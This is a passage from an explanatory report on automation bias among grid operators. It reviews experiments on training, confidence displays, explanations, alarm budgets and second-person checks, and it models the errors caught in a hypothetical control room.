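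Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more under time pressure. In most cases an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was sometimes wrong. Participants could then keep or change their own answer. The researchers measured automation bias only on the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

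The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, less than half the public's rate of 9.0%. Both figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the trials include those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

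Teaching about AI may have contributed to this, but nobody randomly assigned people to attend West Point. The academy selects its students, which alone could produce the result if those students are more careful, more motivated or better at the task. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, so the ones who did may have been especially willing. They were also more likely to study science or engineering (59% compared with 36%) and to be men. They took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

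The results on the practice pictures suggest another explanation. The cadets identified 77% of them correctly and the public 52%. With two possible answers, the public's score was close to chance, even though they had unlimited time. People who know they are guessing have a good reason to take advice. If many members of the public never learned to tell the aircraft apart, or clicked through the survey without much effort, they would have followed more wrong advice than the cadets regardless of what either group knew about AI.

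Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, AI background, trust in AI, sex and age, and the cadets still made fewer errors. Any one of these differences is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but unmeasured differences, such as effort, still could. The adjusted results also count against the idea that AI teaching was responsible. If it were, people with a stronger AI background should have made fewer errors, but AI background scores did not predict errors once the model included the other factors. Those scores came from a short survey and included only two questions about factual knowledge, so they may have missed whatever West Point teaches well.

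The cadets also changed their answers about half as often as the public after advice from a human analyst. Explanations that concern only AI don't easily account for this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were more confident in their own answers and had better reason to be.

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That would be sensible in real life, but in this experiment the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so paying attention to the description didn't help anyone tell good advice from bad.

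A stronger test of calibration is whether cadets made better use of correct advice than the public. Kahn and colleagues report that they did not. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high because they seem to include people who were already right and agreed with the AI, so had no reason to change their answer. The public's figure is based on 1,592 trials, which is about the number of easier pictures on which 702 people would have received AI advice of any kind. It is unclear how often either group rejected correct advice that contradicted their own answer.

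Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Testing this would require randomly assigning similar people to a course on AI or on something else, then giving both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. A trial in which everyone has taken the AI course can show how often trained people still make errors, but not how many errors the course prevented.

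### How long the effect lasts

Utilities usually train operators months before they need to apply the lesson. The experiments provide little evidence on whether training still works after such a long delay. Skitka's students started their flights after five minutes of practice, and Bahner and colleagues tested theirs on the same day the students learned to use the aid.

In another process control experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. A week later, they took a three-hour test that contained both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, so here too people learned narrowly from failures. The training had also left the groups with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test. This suggests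 that a few hours with the real tool can undo some of what people learned in training, though it doesn't prove that any effect on errors also disappeared, since trusting an aid and checking it are different things.

The invented control room shows how much fading could matter. Its operators check 30% of the tool's recommendations and, with checks that expose 90% of errors, catch 5.4 of the 20 errors a year. Suppose that training persuades them to check 50%. They then catch

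20 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 9

errors a year, at the cost of 200 more checks. If the rate fades to 40%, they catch 7.2, and half the gain is gone.

An increase to 50% is a reasonable assumption. If training reduced the 14.6 uncaught errors by the same proportion as Skitka's explanation reduced commission errors, about 9.8 would remain and operators would catch 10.2, which would require a checking rate of about 56%. But her students had just heard the explanation, so the figure applies better to the first day after a course than to the rest of the year.

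Refresher sessions can make up some of the loss. Suppose checking rises to 50% after each session and falls steadily towards 30% over the following year.

| Sessions a year | Average checking rate | Errors caught a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 5.4 |
| One | 40% | 7.2 |
| Two | 45% | 8.1 |
| Four | 47.5% | 8.55 |

Operators catch 1.8 more errors with the first session, another 0.9 with the second, and less than half an error more with the third and fourth combined. If checking declines faster, frequent sessions become more valuable. If it dropped back to 30% in three months, a single session would raise the year's average to only 32.5%, and operators would catch less than half an extra error. Choosing a sensible interval between sessions requires knowing how fast checking declines, and none of these experiments measured that over months.

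The effect of training may fade faster in a control room than in a laboratory because operators see the automation fail less often. In the 100-minute test by Bahner and colleagues, the aid failed on 3 of 14 faults, so the students soon met another failure that confirmed the lesson. With the invented tool, if each of five crews checked half of what it saw, each would find fewer than two errors a year.

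### The best case for training

The most persuasive argument for training is that it can reduce omission errors, which a confidence figure beside a recommendation can't do. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had practised with faults the aid missed used the same screen as the others, but far fewer of them overlooked the first fault it missed afterwards. Practice with failures may be one of the few remedies for omission errors available to a utility that can't change its software.

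Practice would be most valuable with a tool that rarely fails. If each of the five crews met one dangerous fault that the tool didn't report, and they behaved like the students, about four crews would overlook the fault after only a warning, compared with about one after practice.

Practice also doesn't require anyone to know in advance which recommendations are doubtful, whereas building a good confidence display does. A trainer can start with a few plausible failures. But the effect is narrow, so the choice of failures matters, and the trainer would have to learn from incidents and add new cases as the tool changes.

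Morewedge and colleagues (2015) and Sellier and colleagues (2019) found lasting benefits from training people against other common errors of judgment. This offers some hope that the effects of training against over-reliance on automation could also last, but it is less certain that the findings carry over to automated advice. Training that improves how people weigh evidence might have helped the students who looked at every relevant reading and still made the wrong repair. It seems less likely to help an operator who never looks at the frequency chart, because that operator has no evidence to weigh.

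On this evidence, a utility could reasonably expect a good explanation of automation bias to reduce commission errors soon after the course, and practice with problems the tool missed to reduce omission errors the first time the tool misses a real one. It shouldn't expect the explanation to reduce omission errors or the practice to reduce commission errors, and it has no sound basis yet for expecting a general AI course to reduce either. These experiments don't show how experienced grid operators would respond, or how anyone would behave after six months with a tool that is right 98% of the time.

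A utility with a simulator could investigate some of this itself. It could randomly choose which crews train first, then run every crew through the same exercises, in which the automation makes some wrong recommendations and fails to report some problems. It could repeat the test six months later, before training the remaining crews. It would also have to count the correct recommendations that crews reject.

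## Experiments on confidence displays and uncertainty visualization

Training gives operators general reasons to doubt a tool, while a confidence display should show them which recommendations to doubt. In experiments, people follow advice more readily when the confidence figure beside it is high. The displays improve decisions less reliably, because better decisions also require accurate figures and some way of finding the right answer without the tool's advice.

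### Where the figure comes from

Many tools already calculate a confidence figure. A model that predicts whether a line will overload calculates a probability for each possible answer and outputs the more probable one. If the probability of an overload is 0.85, the display can show "overload, 85%". Language models have no such simple figure for a whole answer, but users can prompt them to state their confidence in words. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that some of these models give wrong answers with high confidence.

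Forecast ranges usually come from an ensemble, a large set of forecasts for the same hours. Forecasters run several weather models, or run one model many times with slightly different starting conditions, and convert each result into a power forecast. For each hour, 10% of the forecasts fall below the 10th percentile, or P10, and 90% fall below P90, so a band from P10 to P90 covers the middle 80%.

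The overload model's 85% depends on the data the model was trained on, and the width of the band shows how much the forecasts differ. Neither directly measures the chance of being right, so someone still has to compare both with what happened.

### Calibration and distribution shift

A confidence of 90% is calibrated if 90% of the recommendations that carry this figure turn out to be right. More generally, for every confidence c that the display can show,

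P(recommendation is right | display shows c) = c.

Likewise, the actual value should fall inside a calibrated band from P10 to P90 on 80% of occasions.

A utility can test whether a tool's displayed confidence matches its accuracy by grouping past recommendations by confidence and counting how many were right. If only 150 of 200 recommendations marked 90% were right, the tool is overconfident, and the developer can correct the display to show 75% for such cases. The test needs many cases because, with 100 recommendations and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 84 to 96 correct ones.

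A calibrated confidence display can still be useless. The invented tool from earlier sections is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, so a display showing 98% beside every recommendation would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help operators decide which ones to check. For that, the figures must also differ between good and bad advice.

When a tool is rarely wrong, even its doubtful recommendations have high confidence scores. In an earlier example, a display marked 100 recommendations as doubtful, and 12 of them were wrong. Calibrated confidence is therefore 88% for that group, compared with 99.1% for the rest. An operator could easily find 88% reassuring, although these recommendations are more than 13 times as likely to be wrong as the others, so a plain flag might work better than a percentage.

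Distribution shift breaks calibration because the calibration test covers only conditions like those in the past data. Suppose the overload model was trained on three years of data from when the region had few batteries, and large batteries now charge at midday. Power flows in patterns absent from that data, but the model calculates its probabilities as before. The operator may see the same 95% as last year for patterns on which the model is right only 70% of the time.

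A forecast band can also stop being accurate. All the forecasts in an ensemble may use the same formula to convert wind speed into power. If the owner of a wind farm changes the turbine settings, every forecast is wrong in the same direction, so the forecasts still agree and the band stays narrow. Developers can recalibrate the display once they have enough outcomes under the new conditions, but operators have to work with the old figures until then. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their reliance as a system's performance fluctuates. That is hard to do when the display is no longer accurate.

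### Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change

In the most encouraging experiment, reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 professional pilots, all flight instructors, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, but only half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a display that showed the current confidence and its trend.

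Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

Pilots in the comparison group knew how often the aid was right, which is much of what an honest warning about a tool provides, but those who also had case-by-case information did better. McGuirl and Sarter did not test practice with failures, so the experiment doesn't show that a display works better than good training.

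These pilots could also see how the aircraft responded, so if the aid's advice was wrong, they had evidence of this from outside the aid and time to try something else. Grid operators are sometimes in the same position. After ordering redispatch, they can watch the line's loading for several minutes, and falling confidence in the recommendation would be a good reason to watch closely. They are worse off with actions such as load shedding, because they can't undo the interruption.

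An earlier icing experiment shows why the aid needed such a display. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the icing condition, and nine had a display that showed commands. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those with no aid, and the drop was particularly large with the command display. So a designer who can't produce trustworthy confidence figures can instead present the tool's assessment of the situation and leave the choice of action to the operator.

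### Better calibrated reliance without better decisions

A display can improve how people rely on a tool without making their decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each characteristic earned that much. They practised on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more, gaining five cents for each correct final answer and losing two for each wrong one.

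In each case, participants made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the model's. Some could see the model's prediction, while others had to decide whether to delegate the case without seeing it. Half of the participants were also told how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that these figures closely matched the model's actual accuracy.

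Participants who saw the confidence figures relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%. Below 60%, they seemed to rely on it somewhat less than participants without the figures, whose reliance hardly varied with the model's confidence. This is the calibrated reliance that confidence displays are meant to produce, and it appeared even when people had to delegate without seeing the prediction.

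Yet their final answers were no more accurate, and the choice of cases shows why. Zhang and colleagues took eight cases from each of five confidence ranges, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. In the lowest range, the model should have been right in about 4.4 of the eight cases, so a participant who rejected its advice could gain only by being right more often than that. Participants correctly noticed that this advice was doubtful, but they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. At high confidence they mostly agreed with the model already, so the display could change few answers.

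In terms of the earlier formula, the display gave participants a good estimate of the chance that the advice was wrong (p), but they had little ability to expose an error (d). The pilots had better evidence available, which may be why their display improved performance. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two experiments also differed in task, participants and stakes.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most important fact, from the model. They told these participants that they had information the model lacked. The extra information made little difference, perhaps because the participants still weren't experts at using it. A grid operator may know that a crew has just reported smoke at a substation, which is far more useful than one extra column in a table.

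Designers can also use a model's confidence to decide how much time people spend on each case. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes a study in which this reduced bias and improved joint performance on cases where the model was wrong and its confidence was low. The approach would need care in a control room, where the 15-minute limit applies regardless of the tool's confidence.

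### When the display is overconfident

Li and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people looked at city photographs and decided whether each came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After each answer, a simulated AI gave its own answer and a confidence figure. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants did ten practice tasks without learning the correct answers, and then 30 more.

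A second experiment, with another 126 people, repeated this with what amounts to a short training course. Before the practice tasks, participants read whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with an example of what that meant. After each task they learned whether their final answer was right, and after all the practice tasks they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

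| Average confidence shown | Extra information in practice | Noticed the miscalibration | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 28.6% | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% (accurate) | No | – | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26.2% | 69.6% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76.2% | 44.9% | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | – | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 73.8% | 46.1% | 8.0 |

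An error of ten percentage points in the AI's average stated confidence cut its benefit by about 40%. People with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong advice, and people with the underconfident one rejected more of its correct advice. Most of them thought the confidence figures were appropriate. Control room operators would probably find it just as hard to notice a shift in calibration in a tool that gives them little feedback.

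With the extra information, about three quarters of the participants now knew that the AI's confidence figures were too high or too low. Participants with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence figures, although the answers were as accurate as before.

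This isn't surprising, because the example they had read was of an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time. Nobody had told them that their own AI's figures were ten points too high on average, so they couldn't just subtract ten. Operators might do better with a specific correction, such as "on days with heavy snow, read 90% as 75%". But if the utility knows the correction, it should ask the developer to build it into the display.

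The experiment is also limited because Li and colleagues set the average confidence for each group and let individual figures vary only within 15 points of it. This tests how people respond to figures that are too high or too low overall, but it is a weaker test of whether people can use a display to separate good advice from bad.

Other research on displaying uncertainty has produced mixed results. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites earlier studies in which information about high uncertainty reduced people's trust too much, and another in which a confidence percentage had little effect when shown beside the model's overall accuracy. Users often want information about uncertainty but find it hard to understand.

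*Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an earnings-estimation tool during their normal work. Different ways of framing the uncertainty in its estimates did not affect trust and reliance uniformly. The drivers' intention to keep relying on the tool depended partly on how accurate they thought its estimates had been. Control room operators who use a tool for months will also have their own impression of its accuracy, and may give this more weight than the confidence figure on the screen.

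### Explanations as a remedy

The experiments give little reason to expect that showing operators why a tool gave its output will by itself reduce over-reliance, though it is an obvious solution if the problem is that operators cannot see how the tool works.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested a common type of explanation, a bar chart showing how much each fact about a person had pushed the model towards predicting a high or low income. They hoped participants would recognize uncertain predictions because no single fact would stand out. But participants relied on the model about equally at all levels of model confidence, as they did with no explanation, and their final answers were no more accurate. Only nine people saw the explanations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

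More recent studies have found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. They were free to follow the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time. Their confidence increased without a matching gain in accuracy. The experiment was also small, with about 27 participants judging by its reported statistics. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that advice from an AI made people slightly more confident, but found no evidence that explanations increased their confidence further.

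In some experiments, explanations seem to help because the AI is much more accurate than its users. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study by Lai and Tan in which the AI detected deception with 87% accuracy and people alone managed 51%. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. This raised their accuracy, but it would also have led them to make more commission errors.

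*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes a credible case to the contrary. It had people solve mazes of varying difficulty with an AI's suggestions. A person can check a path through a maze by tracing it, so an explanation that shows the path may make checking easier than solving the maze again, which would lower c in the earlier formula.

This suggests that a useful explanation in a control room might point to a specific reading the operator can check. If the system displays "Redispatch recommended because line 4 was at 104% at 14:05", the operator knows which meter and time to look up and can see within seconds whether the reading is stale. A chart showing that line loading contributed 60% of the recommendation and temperature 20% doesn't identify a reading to check.

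### Forecast ranges for wind power

A more direct test of uncertainty visualization comes from the power industry. In *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022) designed a game about an offshore wind farm in a storm. Turbines shut down in very strong wind to prevent damage, typically between 21 and 27 metres per second. The player had to decide whether to sell all of the farm's expected output in advance or only half.

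| Amount sold | Shutdown occurs | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −5,000 | +5,000 |
| 50% | 0 | +2,500 |

If q is the chance of a shutdown, selling everything earns 5,000 − 10,000q on average, and selling half earns 2,500 − 2,500q. A player should therefore sell everything only if the chance of a shutdown is below one third, or about 33%.

A single-line forecast doesn't show the chance of a shutdown. In one of the game's cases, it gave little or no sign of one, while the upper percentiles of the ensemble's wind speeds clearly indicated the risk. The turbines were most likely to keep running, but that isn't enough to justify selling everything.

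Möhrlen and colleagues first used the game at a workshop of IEA Wind, the International Energy Agency's wind research programme, and then opened it to the public. In total, 120 people played. In each of 20 cases, players made a decision using single-line forecasts, then saw the ensemble forecasts and could change it. They earned more with the ensemble forecasts, and the highest scores all came from decisions made with them. The spread of the middle half of the scores was also about a third smaller. More uniform decisions would help a control room, where different shifts should ideally handle the same storm in the same way.

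But the players always saw the ensemble second, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the case again. On the other hand, people are often reluctant to abandon a decision, which would make the ensemble look less useful than it was. Möhrlen and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't show how well people decide with ensemble forecasts alone. They designed a second game in which players see the two kinds of forecast in separate blocks, in random order, and say how confident they are in each decision.

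In the first game, when the visible uncertainty was low, players wrongly expected no shutdown and took a risk that turned out badly. A narrow band means that the forecasts agree, but they may agree on a wind speed close to the limit, even though the band may seem to mean that nothing unusual will happen. The turbines also react to short gusts, so even an excellent forecast of the average wind leaves some doubt about a shutdown, which a band for wind speed doesn't show. A single figure for the chance of a shutdown could show it, if the forecasters could calibrate that figure.

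Fleischhut and Möhrlen conclude in *Overview, demonstration and results of probabilistic forecasting game* that uncertainty forecasts make decisions better informed but no simpler, and that using them requires education or experience. IEA Wind's *Workstream Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2022) presents the games partly as a way to provide this. Players learn from repeated decisions with feedback instead of from a description of what the percentiles mean. The project therefore treats training as part of the remedy for difficulties with a display. The remedy may also require new software, since energy management systems, according to Möhrlen and colleagues, work with single values and can't use a range.

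### Alarms under a limited attention budget

Operators can't examine every uncertain recommendation, so some designers want the tool to interrupt them only when its confidence is low. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest based on this idea. About 100 participants wrote software agents that ran a simulated network for a week at a time, in five-minute steps, while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The agents could switch lines, rearrange substations and change generator output. If they failed to meet all demand, the week ended in a blackout.

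An agent could also send an alarm naming one of three areas of the network. Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget, which represented a human operator's time. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day and never exceeded three, so an agent that raised an alarm over every small problem would be unable to send one when it needed to.

Marot and colleagues considered 35 minutes the ideal warning, since an operator needs time to study the problem. They ignored alarms less than 10 minutes before a blackout as too late, and alarms more than an hour before it as too vague. For a valid alarm, the published formula is

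score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × a,

where m is the number of minutes before the blackout, and a is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. An agent that avoided a blackout scored 100, and one that had a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the final result and the cost of running the network the other 70%.

Under this formula, an alarm for the right area 45 minutes ahead scores 60 points. The scores reported for the two best agents fit a more lenient version, which divides the timing error by 25 before squaring it and would give the same alarm 84 points. Under that version, eight of their nine valid alarms received only the reduced score for a wrong area. Choosing among three areas at random would have been right for about three of the nine.

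Both agents got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over about 130 simulated days. Some of the alarms beyond those five may have marked real dangers that the agent then averted, but a human operator would still have had to investigate them all.

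Marot and colleagues also added simple alarm rules to two other agents, one that took no action and one that was a capable expert system. The results suggest that better tools may not be easier to supervise. A rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded gave 14 valid alarms in 24 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the expert system. A more advanced rule, which simulated the loss of further lines, raised these counts to 21 and 13. The passive agent failed for obvious reasons, while the expert system solved the obvious problems, which left failures that were harder to predict.

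The same could be true of other decision-support tools. As developers correct easily recognised mistakes, the tool may be confident in a larger share of the errors that remain. A confidence display could then flag a smaller proportion of the errors even as the tool improved.

No human operators took part in the contest. The designers assumed the size of the budget, the penalty for a missed warning and the 35 minutes. The contest shows how well software could predict its own failures in 2021, but not whether operators would act on the alarms or keep watching the network when there were none.

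### Training and display in one experiment

The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to randomly assign operators to receive training, a confidence display, both or neither. None of the experiments described here did this. The survey of explainable AI lists training and confidence displays as separate features that researchers vary.

Skitka's experiment on warnings came close by combining different instructions with a prompt to verify. But the prompt appeared beside both right and wrong directions, so it didn't help students choose what to check. Li and colleagues came closer by adding information and feedback to a confidence display. But they did this in two separate experiments, and everyone saw confidence figures, so their results can't show what the training would have done without a display.

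Many display experiments include more training than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone 20 practice cases with feedback. In the maze experiment, participants practised alone and then with the AI, because people in the pilot study had behaved erratically until they were familiar with it. These experiments measure what a display adds for people who have just practised with it. A utility that installs the display without giving operators any practice may not get the same result.

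An experiment with four groups should include a period in which the display is badly calibrated. Training and the display might look interchangeable while the display works, but the invented control room suggests that they would differ once the display fails.

### The scenario with a confidence display

Without a display, operators in the invented control room check 30% of recommendations and catch 5.4 of the 20 errors a year. Suppose that a new display flags 15 of the 20. Operators check 90% of the flagged recommendations and still check 30% of the others, and a check exposes 90% of errors as before. They catch

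15 × 0.90 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 13.5

errors a year, two and a half times as many.

Conditions then change, and the display flags only 5 of the 20 errors. Meanwhile operators have learned that unflagged advice is nearly always right, and now check only 10% of it. They catch

5 × 0.90 × 0.90 + 15 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.4

errors, the same number as without a display. If the display flagged fewer than five, they would do worse than before the utility installed it. With no errors flagged they would catch 1.8.

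Both the display and the operators' habits contribute to this decline. The table shows how many errors operators catch at different rates of checking unflagged advice.

| Unflagged advice checked | Display flags 15 errors | Display flags 5 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 14.4 | 10.8 |

While the display works, training that raised the rate from 10% to 50% would catch only 1.8 more errors a year, which may not justify several hundred extra checks. After the shift, the same training would catch 5.4 more. The training is therefore useful mainly in case the display fails. Zhang and colleagues' participants relied more on a model when its confidence was high, which suggests that operators would get into the habit of not checking unflagged advice even if nobody encouraged it.

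The utility might not notice the failure from its records. Operators catch an average of 1.35 errors a year in unflagged advice both before the shift, when they check 30% of it and it contains five errors, and after, when they check 10% of it and it contains 15. The total number of errors they catch falls from 13.5 to 5.4, which could make the tool seem to have improved. To detect the failure, someone would have to check a random sample of unflagged recommendations at a constant rate, including in months when operators see no reason to.

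## Experiments on required checks, by a second person or before the advice is accepted

A confidence display leaves operators to decide whether a recommendation needs checking, so it stops helping when its figures go wrong. A required check applies even when nobody sees a reason for doubt. A utility could introduce one in four ways:

- Two operators watch the same automation in parallel, and either can raise a problem.
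- One operator decides, and a second reviews the decision before anyone carries it out.
- The operator records a judgment before the software reveals its recommendation.
- Separate software tests every recommendation, for instance by calculating the power flows that would result from it.

Psychologists have tested the first three, mostly with students and online volunteers, and found them less helpful than one might expect a double check to be. The support for a separate calculation comes more from engineering than from experiments with people.

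### Two people watching the same automation

In the invented control room, one operator catches 5.4 of the 20 errors a year, or 27%. If a second operator checks just as often and quite independently, an error gets through only when both miss it. Together they catch

20 × (1 − 0.73 × 0.73) = 9.3

errors, at the cost of another 300 checks.

The flight simulations show little sign of such a gain. In Skitka's experiment with varied instructions, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The pilot in each pair steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments, but also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as individuals did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report this result. In a parallel simulation at NASA, two-person crews of professional pilots showed automation bias, but no pilots flew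 alone for comparison.

The students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directions, or 54%. If the co-pilots had caught errors independently and as often as a lone student, pairs would have followed only about 29%, or 1.8 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, Skitka would very probably have detected a drop that large. She could still have missed a small benefit, and the multiplication problems may have kept the co-pilots too busy to help, though a second operator in a control room usually has other work too.

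*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on how hard each person worked. Participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system, which some did alone and others did with a partner. Those who expected only the team's performance to count made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. The combined results of two partners were no better than those of one person.

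A 25% drop in each person's performance doesn't fully explain that last result. If partners missed failures independently, two people who each found a quarter fewer failures would together still find more than one person working alone, unless that person found more than about 89% of them. Either people working alone found nearly all the failures, partners tended to miss the same ones, or the experiments were too small to show a modest advantage.

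The same arithmetic shows how much effort two operators in the invented control room could withdraw before the second one became useless.

| Who checks | Share of errors each person catches | Errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 27% | 5.4 |
| Two, with full effort | 27% | 9.3 |
| Two, each catching a quarter less | 20.25% | 7.3 |
| Two, each catching a third less | 18% | 6.6 |
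| Two, each catching almost half less | 14.6% | 5.4 |

### Why shared responsibility lowers effort

Social loafing is people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen, a task somewhat like monitoring.

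Loafing sounds like laziness, but the formula for when a check pays shows that it can also be a reasonable response to having a partner. Let q be the chance that the partner catches an error. A person's own check then matters only if the partner misses it, so checking pays when

p × d × (1 − q) × L > c,

where p is again the chance of an error, d the chance that a check exposes it, L the loss from acting on it and c the cost of checking. In the earlier example, a check was worth 360 dollars to an operator working alone. It is worth 263 dollars if the partner catches 27% of errors, and only 36 dollars if the partner catches 90%. With a check that costs 150 dollars, an operator who believes in a very careful partner will stop checking. If both operators believe this about each other, nobody checks.

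The formula also leaves out blame. When two people share a task and the utility records only the team's result, neither can expect much credit for a catch or much criticism for a miss. The experiments suggest this matters a great deal. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, partners who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and two of them found more failures than one. In a similar experiment, described in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who knew only that a crewmate was monitoring the same process cross-checked less than those who also knew that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring.

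Holding people accountable doesn't always work, however. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on airline-type pilots in a simulator, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who personally felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this could mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

A utility that wants to give operators individual feedback also has to decide what to measure. A crew in the hypothetical control room sees about four wrong recommendations a year, far too few to tell whether an operator is careful or just lucky. Counting how often an operator opens the live meter reading before accepting a recommendation gives a quicker measure, but operators who know they are being measured this way may open the reading without considering what it shows.

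### Reviewing a colleague's decision

The second person to check has even more reason to relax, because the first operator has already removed some of the errors. If the first operator catches 5.4 of the 20 errors, about 1.5% of the recommendations that reach the reviewer are wrong. If the first operator catches 18, only about 0.2% are wrong. The reviewer can then check hundreds of recommendations without finding an error, and so learns to treat checking as unnecessary.

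The first operator may relax as well, knowing that someone will look at the decision later. Suppose the first operator now catches 18% of errors and the reviewer, who mostly glances at the result, catches 5% of the rest. Together they catch

20 × 0.18 + 16.4 × 0.05 = 4.4

errors, fewer than the 5.4 that one operator caught alone. These reductions in effort are assumptions, but they show how a second signature could make a control room less safe.

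People also seem to loaf when a machine has done the first inspection. *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* describes an experiment by Cymek and her colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin, in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic components for faults such as bad welds. One group worked alone, and the other double-checked components that a robot had supposedly inspected. People treated the robot much as they treat human partners. Cymek told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know someone is watching them. She and her colleagues expect motivation to fall further in long shifts with routine tasks and little feedback.

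Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, extend the idea to people who follow an AI's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them. On this view, a grid operator using a decision-support tool is already the second checker, after the software. A colleague who reviews the operator's decision is the third, and has two apparent reasons to assume it is right, because both the software and the operator have already worked on the problem.

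Hiding the first person's answer can keep the second person's effort up. Two operators could each work out a switching plan and then compare results, a kind of check that ranks above an ordinary review in the hospital hierarchy of actions. The second operator can't agree with a plan they haven't seen. They can still do the work poorly, but a poor plan will often differ from the first and so attract attention.

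### Recording a judgment before the advice appears

Designers can use cognitive forcing to apply the same principle to one operator working with a tool. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

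Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar. They selected each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and recommended replacing another.

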